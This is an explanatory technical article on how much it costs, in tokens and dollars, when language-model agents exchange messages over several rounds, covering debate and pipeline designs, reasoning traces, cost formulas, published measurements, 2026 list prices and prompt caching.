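# What it costs for language-model agents to exchange messages over several rounds

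## How agents exchange messages and why the same text is paid for repeatedly

A large language model is a program that continues the text it is given as input. A language-model agent is one running instance of such a model, with its own instructions and input text. Developers often put several agents on the same problem. Each agent writes an answer or a piece of work, an ordinary program copies some of that output into the other agents' inputs, and the agents write again. Each such step is called a round, and the copied text is called a message. The agents work independently in round 1 and receive messages from round 2 on. The exchange can raise accuracy, but it also multiplies the cost, because a message written once goes into several inputs and whoever runs the system pays for it in each of them.

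### Tokens, calls and the context window

Models process text in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb for English of about four characters, or three-quarters of a word, per token. The count varies with the model and the language, and a capital letter or a leading space can change how a word splits.

A model call is a single request in which the caller supplies input tokens and the model generates output tokens. The context window is the largest number of tokens that one call can hold, counting both input and output. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens for that model, with at most 922,000 for input and 128,000 for output. Anthropic offers windows of a million tokens on its recent Claude models. Its *Context windows* compares the window to a "working memory" and warns that accuracy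 and recall degrade as it fills, so a long input can make the output less accurate as well as cost more money.

The comparison with memory is misleading in one respect, because the model retains nothing when the call ends. The next call starts from whatever input the caller supplies. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes the interface as stateless and tells developers to send the full conversation every time. In its examples, a greeting takes 12 input tokens and the reply takes 6 output tokens. A later call that adds a six-word question takes 30 input tokens, because the caller sends the greeting and a reply again before the question.

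Providers offer to store the conversation so developers don't have to resend it, but the old text remains part of the input. Anthropic has a beta feature that lets a developer send only the new messages, although the stored thread expires five minutes after its last request. OpenAI lets a developer chain a new request to a stored one, but still bills all the earlier tokens in the chain as input.

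The stateless design also makes agents easy to connect. Anthropic's interface accepts a conversation history that did not come from Claude, so a developer can write the earlier replies by hand or paste in another model's output. The receiving model processes a message from another agent as ordinary input text.

### Prefill, decoding and the KV cache

Reading and writing put different loads on the hardware. Most current language models are transformers, networks that pass text through a stack of layers. In each attention layer, the model computes two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value. To process a later token, the model compares it with the earlier keys to decide how much weight each earlier token gets, then combines their values using those weights. A token's keys and values depend only on the token itself and the text before it, so they stay the same as the text grows,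 and the server stores them for the rest of the call. Without this store, called the KV cache, the model would have to reprocess the entire text for every token it writes.

A call has two stages. In prefill, the model processes the input and fills the KV cache. The whole input is available from the start, so the hardware can process many tokens in parallel. In decoding, the model writes its output one token at a time, because each token depends on the one before it. Every decoding step reads the model's weights and the KV cache from memory but produces only one token per conversation. Servers reduce this overhead by decoding for many users at once, but an output token still generally takes more machine time than an input token. For the user, 2,000 extra input tokens usually add little delay, while 2,000 extra output tokens can add many seconds.

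Output tokens are also priced higher than input tokens. OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Astra. For its older o1 model, the prices were $15 and $60. Providers set these ratios for commercial as well as technical reasons, so they are not measurements of the hardware. At GPT-6 Astra's prices, once a message has been included in five inputs, reading it has cost as much as writing it.

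A server can keep the KV cache after a call ends. A later call whose input begins with exactly the same text can then skip prefill for that part. Providers sell this as prompt caching and charge a lower rate for the reused text. When a program copies agent A's answer into agent B's input, however, B's call can't reuse A's keys and values for that answer. They depend on the text before the answer, which is different in B's input, so B's call has to compute them again.

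### One debate among three agents

The best-known design for exchanging messages is debate, in which agents answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) sets out the version that most later work starts from. Its models are long out of date, but the loop is still in use, and the paper's code shows which text is sent to which agent. The script for grade-school maths problems runs three instances of GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, over two rounds.

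In round 1 the program makes three separate calls to the model. Each contains the question, a request to explain the reasoning and an instruction to end with a single number. The three inputs are identical, so the answers differ only because the model generates words partly at random.

In round 2, the program appends a new request to agent A's conversation, which already holds the question and A's own answer. The request contains the full answers of B and C, an instruction to use them as additional information, and the question again. The program does the same for B and C. The calls run one after another, but each agent sees only its peers' round-1 answers, even if a peer has already revised its answer. After the debate, the evaluation code takes the most common final number as the group's answer.

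With A1 standing for agent A's answer in round 1, and so on, the six calls look like this:

| Call | Text in the input | Text written |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Round 1, agent A | question | A1 |
| Round 1, agent B | question | B1 |
| Round 1, agent C | question | C1 |
| Round 2, agent A | question, A1, B1, C1, question | A2 |
| Round 2, agent B | question, B1, A1, C1, question | B2 |
| Round 2, agent C | question, C1, A1, B1, question | C2 |

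If the question has 100 tokens and every answer has 300, the agents write 1,800 tokens in all and read 3,600, ignoring the short instructions. They read the question nine times (900 tokens) and each of the three round-1 answers three times (2,700 tokens). Each of those answers is read by the two other agents and by the agent that wrote it, because that agent also has nothing left from round 1 except what the program sends back.

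A third round shows a design choice that two rounds hide. Du and colleagues' code keeps adding to the same conversation, so in round 3 every agent reads the answers from round 1 again as well as those from round 2. This is a full-transcript history. Chen, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Signals Driven Multi-LLM Debate for Efficient and Accurate Reasoning*, write the basic debate loop differently. Leaving out the step that turns text into tokens, agent $j$'s input in round $t+1$ is

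$$x^{(j)}_{t+1} = Q \,\Vert\, y^{(j)}_t \,\Vert\, \mathrm{Concat}_{k \neq j}\; y^{(k)}_t$$

where $Q$ is the question, $y^{(j)}_t$ is the agent's own last answer, the final term strings together the last answers of all the others, and $\Vert$ means that one text follows another. Everything older drops out, which makes this a latest-round history. In round 2 the two designs differ only in the repeated question. In round 3, with the same token counts as before, the three agents together read 6,300 tokens under the full transcript and 3,000 under the latest-round version.

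Cost also limited the original experiments in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, which mostly used three agents and two rounds. When a larger group produced more text than the context window could hold, the experiments used summaries of the other agents' answers.

### Debate, pipelines and lead agents

Debate among peers is one of several ways to arrange agents. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (Tillmann, 2025) describes such arrangements as directed graphs, in which an arrow from one agent to another means that the second can see the first one's output. Each arrow therefore means paying again for that output when the second agent reads it.

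In a debate, every pair of agents usually exchanges messages in both directions. People use debate because separate attempts at a question may contain different mistakes, and an agent that sees another attempt has a chance to correct its own. Recent versions often add variety on purpose. *Context Learning for Multi-Agent Discussion* (2026) describes a typical set-up in which each agent starts with instructions that represent a different approach to the problem, and the discussion aims at consensus.

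In a fixed pipeline, messages pass in one direction. People use pipelines when they can name a task's stages in advance, so that each agent can concentrate on one stage. Huang, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *What Should Agents Say?*, test a common example with four agents: a Planner writes a plan, a Critic reviews it, a Refiner revises it and a Solver produces the answer. How much the agents reread depends on which messages the program keeps. If every message stays in a shared history, the plan goes into three later inputs, the critique into two and the revised plan into one. If each agent sees only the previous agent's message, each of those texts goes into one input.

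Huang and colleagues also compared the two patterns, using three sizes of Qwen3, a family of open-weight models, on maths, science and common-sense questions. Debate used roughly 100,000 tokens per problem on average, while a pipeline that exchanged unrestricted text and kept the full history used between 25,000 and 33,000. Debate was also more accurate, by about five to eight percentage points depending on the model. Rereading explains only part of the gap in tokens. The debate had four agents and three rounds, so it made at least twelve calls, compared with the pipeline's four, and each extra call also wrote new text.

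In the third pattern, a lead agent splits the task among workers, reads their results, and then either assembles the answer or hands out more work. People use it for tasks that break into separate parts, because the workers can run at the same time and each needs only the material for its own part. Tillmann classes designs that give some agents special authority as hierarchical. Tillmann also lists orchestrators among the recurring roles, along with imitation software firms made up of a chief executive, programmer, reviewer and tester. OpenAI's programming interface now includes multi-agent orchestration.

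Workers that never see one another's output avoid the copying that occurs in debate, where every agent receives every other agent's messages. However, any background that all workers need must still go into each worker's input. The lead agent's conversation also grows with each report, so the lead rereads the earlier reports each time it makes a new decision.

### The reasoning trace and the visible answer

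In the 2023 debate, the explanation and the answer were a single text. Prompted to explain its reasoning, the model wrote it out, and the program copied the whole text. Separating the explanation from the answer would have gained little, because the text was only a few hundred tokens long.

Reasoning models, an early one of which is described in OpenAI's *o1*, write a long internal chain of thought before they respond. Their output has two parts, this reasoning trace and the visible answer, which is often short. Anthropic's format returns them as separate blocks. OpenAI hides the trace but still bills it as output. A sample usage record in OpenAI's *Reasoning models* lists 1,186 output tokens, of which 1,024 were reasoning, leaving 162 for everything else. OpenAI says a response may use anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens. If the model reaches its output limit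 while still reasoning, the developer can pay for the whole call and receive no visible answer, so in a group of agents there is no message to pass on.

Generating a long trace once may well be worth the cost, since the model uses it to work out the problem. But the cost grows when later inputs include the trace, because, as Huang and colleagues point out, every later agent must process it again as part of the shared history. In the three-agent debate, each of the three round-1 outputs goes into three inputs, which makes nine copies. With the sizes in OpenAI's sample, nine copies of the visible part come to about 1,460 tokens, and nine copies of the full output to about 10,670. If each trace were 10,000 tokens long, forwarding them would add 90,000 input tokens in round 2 alone.

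Some text is billed repeatedly even when agents exchange only short answers, because an agent's next input can include its own earlier reasoning trace. Anthropic bills thinking tokens as output, then bills them again as input on later calls if they stay in the conversation. Its recent models keep them by default, while many of its older models drop them. OpenAI made a similar change with its GPT-5.6 models, which by default include whatever earlier reasoning is available, while its previous models left out reasoning from earlier turns. Both companies let developers change the default. In the debate with 10,000-token traces, three of the nine copies are agents' own traces returned to them. Those three would add 30,000 tokens to the input for round 2 even if no agent saw another's reasoning.

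Other agents can see a model's full reasoning trace only if the model outputs it as readable text. OpenAI returns reasoning only in encrypted form, so a developer can send it back to a compatible OpenAI model to continue the same conversation but cannot read it or paste it as text into another agent's input. Open-weight models such as Qwen3 write their traces as ordinary text, so a program that forwards their full output will include the trace unless the developer removes it.

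## Estimating how many tokens the agents will read and write

A developer can estimate how many tokens the agents will read before running them, because the program that copies the messages determines how many times each text appears in their inputs. The estimate depends on the number of agents $N$, the number of rounds $R$, the length $q$ of the question and its fixed instructions, and the length $m$ of a message, with both lengths in tokens.

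### Formulas for a debate

Every agent reads the question in every round, which comes to $NRq$ tokens over the whole debate. Round 1 has no messages. With a latest-round history, each agent in a later round reads the $N$ messages of the previous round, its own among them, so the group reads $N^2m$ tokens of messages per round. There are $R-1$ such rounds, and the total input is

$$I_{\text{latest}} = NRq + (R-1)N^2m$$

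With a full-transcript history, an agent in round $r$ reads the messages of all $r-1$ earlier rounds, or $N(r-1)m$ tokens, and the group reads $N^2(r-1)m$. The sum $1+2+\dots+(R-1)$ is $R(R-1)/2$, so

$$I_{\text{full}} = NRq + N^2m\,\frac{R(R-1)}{2}$$

The question term grows in proportion to the number of agents and the number of rounds. The message term is quadratic in the number of agents, whether agents read only the latest round or the full transcript, because each extra agent adds both a message and a reader. Going from four agents to eight therefore quadruples the message tokens. The message term grows linearly with the number of rounds under a latest-round history and quadratically under a full transcript, so going from four rounds to eight multiplies the message tokens by about 2.3 and 4.7, respectively. With $R$ rounds and any number of agents, the full transcript uses $R/2$ times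 as many message tokens as the latest-round history, so the two designs are equal at two rounds and differ by a factor of five at ten.

The message term is also proportional to $m$, usually the easiest of the four numbers to change. Excluding an agent's own message saves less, because it only replaces $N^2$ with $N(N-1)$, which cuts the term by a quarter for four agents and an eighth for eight.

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Memory Compression for Efficient Multi-Agent Debate*, derive the same message term for the full transcript and leave out the question. Tian, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate with Memory Masking*, give a latest-round count that lets every output have its own length. With $m_{i,r}$ for the length of agent $i$'s output in round $r$, input and output together come to

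$$T = NRq + N\sum_{r=1}^{R-1}\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_{i,r} + \sum_{r=1}^{R}\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_{i,r}$$

The middle term covers reading the outputs, and the last term covers writing them. Every output before the final round counts once when an agent writes it and $N$ times when the group reads it. This version suits logs from a real run, where outputs vary a lot in length.

Small details of the program can also change the question term. Du and colleagues' code repeats the question in every request, so an agent in round $r$ reads $r$ copies, and the question term becomes $NqR(R+1)/2$. The repetition hardly matters for a one-line maths problem, but it does if the question is a long contract or a code base.

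### Formulas for pipelines and lead agents

In a pipeline, each agent works once. If each agent reads only the question and the previous message, the total input is $Nq + (N-1)m$. If every message stays in a shared history, the second agent reads one message, the third reads two, and so on, so the total is $Nq + mN(N-1)/2$. This is still quadratic in the number of agents, but the coefficient of the quadratic term is half that of a single debate exchange, and there are no further rounds to multiply it.

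For a lead agent, let $W$ be the number of workers and $D$ the number of times the lead hands out work. The workers make $WD$ calls and the lead makes $D+1$, one before each batch and one after the last. If the lead keeps every report in its conversation, the total input is

$$I_{\text{lead}} = q(WD+D+1) + Wm\,\frac{D(D+1)}{2}$$

This estimate counts a worker's assignment as part of $q$ and leaves out the lead's rereading of its own short notes. The message term is linear in the number of workers and quadratic in the number of batches. Adding workers therefore adds far fewer tokens here than in a debate, and the main risk is a lead that keeps handing out small pieces of work.

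With four agents in every arrangement, the message copies compare as follows:

| Arrangement | Message copies in all inputs |
| --- | --- |
| Pipeline, previous message only | 3 |
| Pipeline, shared history | 6 |
| Lead and three workers, one batch | 3 |
| Lead and three workers, three batches | 18 |
| Debate, four rounds, latest-round history | 48 |
| Debate, four rounds, full transcript | 96 |

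The arrangements do different amounts of work, so the table is not a ranking. A four-round debate makes 16 calls, while a pipeline makes four.

### Four agents and four rounds

In this example, four agents debate a 500-token question for four rounds. In each round, every agent writes 8,000 tokens of reasoning, including the answer at the end. Its message can contain all of that text, a 600-token summary, or only the 20-token answer. Each agent reads all four messages, including its own.

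The question accounts for $4 \times 4 \times 500 = 8{,}000$ input tokens in every version. The remaining input is 48 message copies if agents see only the latest round, or 96 if they see the full transcript.

| Message | Input, latest round | Input, full transcript | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full trace (8,000 tokens) | 392,000 | 776,000 | 128,000 |
| Summary (600 tokens) | 36,800 | 65,600 | 135,200 |
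| Answer only (20 tokens) | 8,960 | 9,920 | 128,000 |

The agents write 16 traces of 8,000 tokens each, whatever they send one another. Summaries add 7,200 output tokens, because each of the four agents writes one for each of the three exchanges and none after the last round.

Most of the saving comes from replacing full traces with summaries, which, with a latest-round history, cuts the total number of tokens read and written from 520,000 to 172,000. Replacing summaries with bare answers cuts the total only to about 137,000, because by then most of the tokens are written rather than read, and the question makes up most of what the agents still read. For the same reason, the choice of history changes the total a great deal when agents share full traces but hardly at all when they share only answers.

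The totals also don't show how much the reading grows each round. With full traces and a full transcript, the group reads 2,000 tokens in round 1, then 130,000, 258,000 and 386,000. The last round accounts for about half of all input, and each agent reads 96,500 tokens in that round before writing anything. In a fifth round, each agent would read 128,500 tokens and write 8,000, which together would overflow a context window of 131,072 tokens, a common size for open-weight models.

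The example makes two assumptions that are worth checking in a real system. The first is that agents keep only the messages from earlier rounds. If a provider's default settings also give each agent its last trace along with the summaries, the agents read another 12 traces, or 96,000 tokens, and the 36,800 in the table becomes 132,800. The second is that agents reason for the same length in every round, which some of the measurements below contradict.

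### Measured token counts in debates

Wu and colleagues report 59,500 tokens for a debate with three agents and five rounds on GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school maths problems. They cite this as a reason for replacing the text history with images. Their formula gives 90 message copies, so if 59,500 is the total across all agents and rounds, the average solution had about 660 tokens, which is long for such problems but possible. The largest single input would then be 12 solutions, or roughly 8,000 tokens, yet they also report that the history outgrew the model's context window by round 5 and had to be truncated. If the figure is instead one agent's history in round 5, each solution had nearly 5,000 tokens. The measurement confirms that short problems can produce long debates, but it isn't a good test of the formula because it's unclear what was counted. Other published totals can be misread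 in the same way, since the sum over all calls can be seven or more times the size of one call, even in a debate this small.

Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) ran a better test in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, using 23 open-weight models, from 0.6 billion to 109 billion parameters, on five tasks. They compared debates of three agents and three rounds with self-consistency, which samples several independent answers from one model and takes the most common. They drew nine samples for self-consistency, so both methods made nine calls per problem. The ratios below are debate divided by self-consistency. The token ratios are medians over the models, and the time is wall-clock time on a workstation with two consumer graphics cards.

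| Task | Tokens written | All tokens | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arithmetic | 1.18 | 2.34 | 1.34 |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 0.84 | 3.36 | 1.32 |
| Academic multiple choice | 0.93 | 3.51 | 1.74 |
| Commonsense questions | 1.10 | 3.80 | 1.82 |
| Short biographies | 1.26 | 4.09 | 1.95 |
| Mean | 1.06 | 3.42 | 1.61 |

The two methods wrote about the same amount, so nearly all of the extra tokens came from reading. Ferreira and colleagues put the debate's input at roughly ten times that of self-consistency. Nine independent samples read $9q$ tokens, and a debate with a full transcript reads $9q + 27m$, which is ten times as much when an answer is three times as long as the question. Adding nine answers of output to each side gives a ratio of 3.25 for all tokens, close to the measured 3.42. The same calculation for a latest-round history, again assuming a tenfold input ratio, gives about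 2.6. The measurements therefore fit a full transcript better, which matches how Ferreira and colleagues describe the debate's later rounds.

The extra reading did not improve accuracy over plain sampling. Across the four automatically scored tasks, average accuracy was 80.4% for a single agent, 84.4% for debate and 84.8% for self-consistency. Self-consistency beat debate by 2.3 points on commonsense questions, and the other three tasks showed no clear difference. In a separate test with mixed teams of models, accuracy rose from 84.6% to 87.2% after the first exchange of answers, then stayed flat through round 5. A full transcript uses the most tokens in those later rounds. These results come from small models on fairly short problems. The token ratios should carry over to larger models more readily than the accuracy results, because the ratios depend mainly on what the program copies.

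Tian and colleagues got similar ratios with four other models. They compared six independent samples with a debate of three agents over two rounds, and in most cases the samples used 0.43 to 0.53 times as many tokens as the debate. The latest-round formula gives $(6q+6m)/(6q+15m)$, which approaches 0.4 when answers are much longer than the question. Among the exceptions, one maths model had a ratio of 0.99 on a set of academic questions, and the reasoning model QwQ-32B had a ratio of 0.85 on one set of competition problems. The formula gives a ratio near 1 when messages are short compared with everything else, but outputs that change length between rounds could also produce one.

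Ferreira and colleagues saw such changes on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, when they let reasoning models think for up to 40,960 tokens per answer. Debates produced 0.6 times as many output tokens as self-consistency in the median case, because agents in later rounds started from their peers' answers and finished sooner. Assuming a fixed output length would overestimate the cost of such a debate. Inputs still reached 100,000 to 112,000 tokens per agent by round 3, or 17,000 to 19,000 for each of the six earlier outputs, which left the agents less room for their own reasoning.

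### Repeated text in software teams

Outside debate, the best breakdown by stage comes from Salim, Khatoonabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Tokenomics*. They logged every call made by ChatDev, which simulates a software company, on 30 programming tasks with OpenAI's GPT-5. On average, 53.9% of the tokens were input, 24.4% were visible output and 21.6% were reasoning. They describe this as about two input tokens per output token, but that ratio leaves out reasoning tokens. Counting those as output lowers it to about 1.2.

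In the running example with full traces and a latest-round history, the agents read about 3 tokens for each token they write. ChatDev's agents read fewer per token written, probably because they mostly talk in pairs, so each message has fewer readers, and because GPT-5's reasoning stays hidden and can't be copied into a message.

The average also hides large differences between stages. Input made up only 6.9% of the tokens while ChatDev was writing the first version of the code, compared with 51.4% during code review and 80.2% during documentation, when agents read a whole program to write a little about it. Code review used 59.4% of all tokens and the initial coding 8.6%. In review, a programmer and a reviewer pass the full code back and forth, even for small corrections. An estimate for this kind of team should therefore treat $m$ as the length of the code and $R$ as the number of review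 cycles.

Input includes text that agents read for the first time, so input's share of all tokens overstates how much text is repeated. In *AgentTaxo*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) examine duplicated tokens, which they call a "communication tax". They sort agents into planners, reasoners and verifiers, and find that much of the duplication arises when a system sends a reasoner's results for checking. *Token Coherence* (2026) cites a benchmark of several multi-agent frameworks in which 86% of tokens were duplicates when agents were arranged as equals and 72% when they worked in sequence.

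The running example gives similar figures. With full traces, the only distinct text in the inputs is the question and the 12 messages of the first three rounds, which total 96,500 tokens. Repeated text therefore makes up 75% of the input with a latest-round history and 88% with a full transcript.

### Agents that use tools

The formulas so far assume that an agent makes one call per round. An agent that can run code or search files makes many. After each action the program adds the result to the agent's conversation and sends everything again. If the agent starts a round with $h$ tokens of input, makes $c$ calls, and each call adds $t$ tokens to the conversation, it reads

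$$ch + t\,\frac{c(c-1)}{2}$$

The messages from other agents are part of $h$, so the agent reads them $c$ times, once per call. With 20 calls in a round, four full traces of 8,000 tokens each add 640,000 input tokens per agent, while four summaries of 600 tokens each add 48,000.

This repetition can use more tokens than the messages the agents send one another. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) tests agents on very long software projects, where the median attempt used 7.6 million tokens and the largest used 877 million. Most of those tokens were old context, such as instructions, tool descriptions and earlier tool results, which the program included again in every call.

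Teams of agents don't always read many more tokens than a single agent. *Autonomous agents for electricity-system planning* (2026) tested single agents and teams on 48 matched pairs of planning problems. Together they read 276 million tokens and wrote 3.8 million, or roughly 122,000 read and 1,700 written per call. The teams wrote 23 times as much as the single agents but read only about twice as much. In 20 of the 48 pairs, the team read no more than the single agent. A single agent on a long task rereads its own growing history, so splitting that history among several agents can offset some of the tokens that messages add. The large multiples for debate come from comparing it with short, independent calls.

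### Agents that choose when to send messages

The $N^2$ term applies to a debate because the agents follow a schedule and each one reads every message. If agents can choose whom to message, the term becomes a guess about their behaviour. Destefanis and Aste (2026) tested this guess in *When Agents Coordinate*, using teams of Claude Sonnet 4.6 coding agents. Any agent could message any other at any time, and logs recorded each message and file operation over 1,902 runs. In one task, the specification of a Python function was split into four parts, and no agent was given all four. In the other, each agent owned one or more steps of a processing chain.

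On the split specification, the average number of messages per run rose from 6.1 with two agents to 28.5 with four and 71.3 with eight. Quadratic growth from the two-agent average would have given about 98 with eight. On the chain, the fitted exponent was 1.92, where 2 is quadratic, so quadratic growth looks like a good assumption over this range.

A budget that multiplies the first few minutes of traffic by the length of the run would be far too high, because much of the growth in messages came from an early round of introductions, in which pairs of agents made contact for the first time. After that, a smaller set of pairs kept talking. Messages per possible sender-recipient pair fell from about three with two agents to 1.27 with eight, and the messages got shorter. In one batch of runs on the split specification, 90% of the pairs that would ever talk had done so within the first fifth of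 the messaging period. In another batch, eight-agent teams took about three-fifths of the period to reach that point.

Overstaffing also caused part of the rise. The specification had only four parts, so four of the eight agents started with none of it. They sent 62% of the messages because they had to ask the others for everything.

Destefanis and Aste removed that problem with a chain of 16 steps, which gave even 16 agents something to do. Messages per run rose from 21.4 with four agents to 47.0 with eight, then stayed at 46.8 with 16. They conclude that adding agents to the largest teams adds no further messaging. That is true of messages sent, but probably not of tokens read. Between eight and 16 agents, messages to a single recipient fell from 34.6 to 12.2 per run, while broadcasts to the whole team rose from 12.3 to 34.0. If every other agent reads each broadcast, total message reads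 rise from about 120 to about 520 per run, which is roughly the fourfold increase that the $N^2$ term implies when the team doubles.

Requiring agents to coordinate through shared files cut the number of tokens that eight-agent teams wrote on the split specification by about 42%, since an agent could write something once instead of messaging each of the other agents. The same rule raised output by 10% on the chain, where agents already passed their work through files.

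These numbers vary a good deal between runs. One set-up on the split specification averaged 31.4 messages per run in one batch and 2.0 in another, with the same model and prompts. Eight agents on that task wrote only about 10,500 tokens of direct messages per run but reread about 10.5 million tokens of stored context. For agents like these, a developer can usually estimate the token count better from the number of calls and the length of each agent's own history than from the number of messages.

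## Turning token counts into money

Providers charge separately for input, output and cached input, which is input whose opening text matches something the provider has recently processed. Anthropic and OpenAI also charge extra for cache writes, which store text so that later calls can match it. To price a design, a developer has to sort its tokens into these groups.

### List prices in late 2026

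Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the company's most capable generally available model at $8 per million input tokens, $40 per million output tokens and $0.20 per million tokens read from the cache. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists cache writes at 1.25 times the input price for five minutes of storage and twice the input price for an hour. For Fable 5.2, developers therefore pay $10 or $16 per million tokens written to the cache, instead of the ordinary $8. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists cache writes at 1.25 times the input price for 30 minutes and 2.5 times for 12 hours.

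Prices in dollars per million tokens:

| Model | Input | Shorter cache write | Longer cache write | Cached input | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 8.00 | 10.00 | 16.00 | 0.20 | 40.00 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.00 | 5.00 | 8.00 | 0.20 | 20.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2.00 | 2.50 | 4.00 | 0.20 | 10.00 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 10.00 | 12.50 | 25.00 | 1.00 | 50.00 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2.00 | 2.50 | 5.00 | 0.10 | 10.00 |
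| GPT-6 Luna | 0.10 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.50 |

Output costs five times as much as input for every model in the table, so without caching, a design that is cheaper on one model is cheaper on all of them if the token counts stay the same. The discount for cached input varies from 90% on GPT-6 Astra to 97.5% on Fable 5.2.

Speed also affects the price. Anthropic halves its input and output prices for batch requests, which it processes later, and charges double for Fable 5.2's fast mode. A debate could use the batch discount, but each round would have to wait for the previous round's batch to finish.

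### Cheaper cached input during 2026

In October 2025, Anthropic charged a tenth of the input price for cached input on every model. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, kept that ratio, at $1.00 for cached input and $10 for fresh input. Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026), a rate card that took effect on August 31, lists Fable 5.1 at $0.25 for cached input, with the other prices unchanged. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) noted that this 75% cut should make long-running agents cheaper to operate. Fable 5.2 lowered the cached price to $0.20, in proportion to the cut in its input price.

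OpenAI's prices for cached input also fell, though not on every model. The price went from $0.40 for GPT-5.6 Sol to $0.20 for GPT-6 Sol, and is now $0.10 for GPT-6.1 Sol. The first cut matched a halving of the input price, but the second came from a larger caching discount. Cached input for GPT-6 Astra stayed at a tenth of the model's input price.

These cuts make caching more valuable, but they also make a cache miss relatively more expensive. On Fable 5, a token that missed the cache cost ten times as much as one that hit it. On Fable 5.2, it costs 40 times as much, or 50 times if the developer also pays to store it.

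### The four-agent debate without caching

In the running example, four agents each write 8,000 tokens of reasoning in each of four rounds. The costs below are at Fable 5.2's prices without caching, and they apply only if the developer can obtain the full traces as text, which some providers prevent.

| Message | Input, latest round | Input, full transcript | Output | Total, latest round | Total, full transcript |
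| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full trace | $3.14 | $6.21 | $5.12 | $8.26 | $11.33 |
| Summary | $0.29 | $0.52 | $5.41 | $5.70 | $5.93 |
| Answer only | $0.07 | $0.08 | $5.12 | $5.19 | $5.20 |

With a latest-round history, replacing full traces with summaries saves $2.56, or about 31%. This is less than the two-thirds cut in tokens because all the savings come from input tokens, which cost less than output tokens.

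Once the agents stop copying traces, output makes up most of the bill. Its share is 95% for summaries and 99% for bare answers, compared with 62% for full traces with a latest-round history. Going from summaries to bare answers saves only another 51 cents, of which 29 cents is the cost of writing the summaries. Shortening every trace by a quarter would save $1.28.

Switching to a cheaper model can save more than any change to the messages. GPT-6.1 Sol's input and output prices are a quarter of Fable 5.2's, so the most expensive version of the debate would cost $2.83 with Sol, if Sol can do the task and writes about as much as Fable.

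### What a cache match requires

According to *Silent and Costly* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), providers require new input to match the stored text exactly, starting from the first token. The match ends where anything has been changed, inserted or moved, and the provider charges everything from there on as fresh input, even text that is word for word the same.

Providers also set a minimum length and a lifetime for cached prompts. *Don't Break the Cache* (Lumer, Nizar and colleagues, 2026) gives typical minimums of 1,024 to 4,096 tokens, depending on the model, and lifetimes from five minutes to 24 hours. The 500-token question in the running example is too short to cache on its own. A five-minute lifetime may also be too short for a debate with long traces, because each round waits for the slowest agent in the previous one, and an agent has to write about 27 tokens per second to finish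 8,000 tokens in five minutes.

Several common habits in multi-agent programming stop the agents' inputs from matching. One is to start each input with the agent's role, such as "You are the critic", which makes the inputs differ within the first few tokens. Putting the role at the end, after the shared material, avoids this. Tool lists that differ between agents cause the same problem if the program puts them near the start.

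The order of messages also affects how much of a cache agents can share. In the debate code by Du and colleagues, each agent's conversation continues from its own answer, so agent A reads A1, B1, C1 and agent B reads B1, A1, C1. The two inputs contain the same answers but match only up to the end of the question. A program that adds messages in the order they arrive can cause the same problem, unless it builds the transcript once and sends that copy to every agent. Agents that run on different models can't share a cache, because each model computes its own keys and values.

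If a program edits old messages, for example by shortening the round-1 messages before round 4, the new prompt stops matching the previous one at the first edit, and the provider has to process everything after that point again.

### Caching full transcripts of traces

A full transcript suits caching because each round only adds text to the end. Suppose first that each agent has its own cache, because its input begins with its own role. In round 4, each agent reads 96,500 tokens, including the 64,500 it already read in round 3. Over the whole debate, the four agents read 386,000 fresh tokens and 390,000 cached ones, and the input cost falls from $6.21 to about $3.17.

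Now suppose all four agents receive the same transcript, followed by any individual instructions. The program sends one agent's call first and waits for the provider to process the transcript before sending the other three, because if it sent all four at once, each could miss the cache. Over the whole debate, only 96,500 input tokens are then fresh and 679,500 come from the cache, so the input costs about $0.91.

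The same calculation for both kinds of history gives these input costs:

| Caching | Latest-round history | Full transcript |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | $3.14 | $6.21 |
| Separate cache for each agent | $3.09 | $3.17 |
| One identical transcript for all agents | $0.83 | $0.91 |

Caching reduces the cost of text repeated across rounds, but it does the same for text repeated across agents only if their inputs begin identically. Starting each agent's input with even a short role description raises the cost of the full transcript from $0.91 to $3.17. With either kind of caching, the full transcript costs only eight cents more than the latest-round history, so the choice between them depends mainly on which gives better answers and whether the transcript fits in the context window.

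The table leaves out minimum lengths, which change the results by a few cents at most, and cache writes, which change them more. If the provider stores every fresh token for five minutes, the full transcript costs $3.94 with separate caches and $1.10 with a shared one. Skipping the last round's write, which no later call will use, lowers the separate-cache cost to $3.68.

Storing the text for an hour raises the cost with separate caches to $6.25, slightly more than without caching. At Anthropic's prices, storing a token for an hour recovers its cost only after two later reads, and with separate caches each stored token is read only about once. The shared transcript still costs only $1.68, because each of its stored tokens is read about seven times.

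Caching also leaves the $5.12 for output unchanged. Even with the shared transcript, the total is $6.03 before cache writes, compared with $5.70 for summaries without caching. Summaries therefore still cost less, though full traces may be worth the difference if they improve the answers enough.

In *Context Has a Price*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) ran different versions of a coding agent side by side on one server, and some versions accidentally reused text that others had just processed. This made one method appear to cost only 8% more than the baseline, but the difference was 36% when they counted only each run's own cache. Anyone comparing two debate designs could make the same mistake by running them at the same time on the same questions.

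### Caching in long agent tasks

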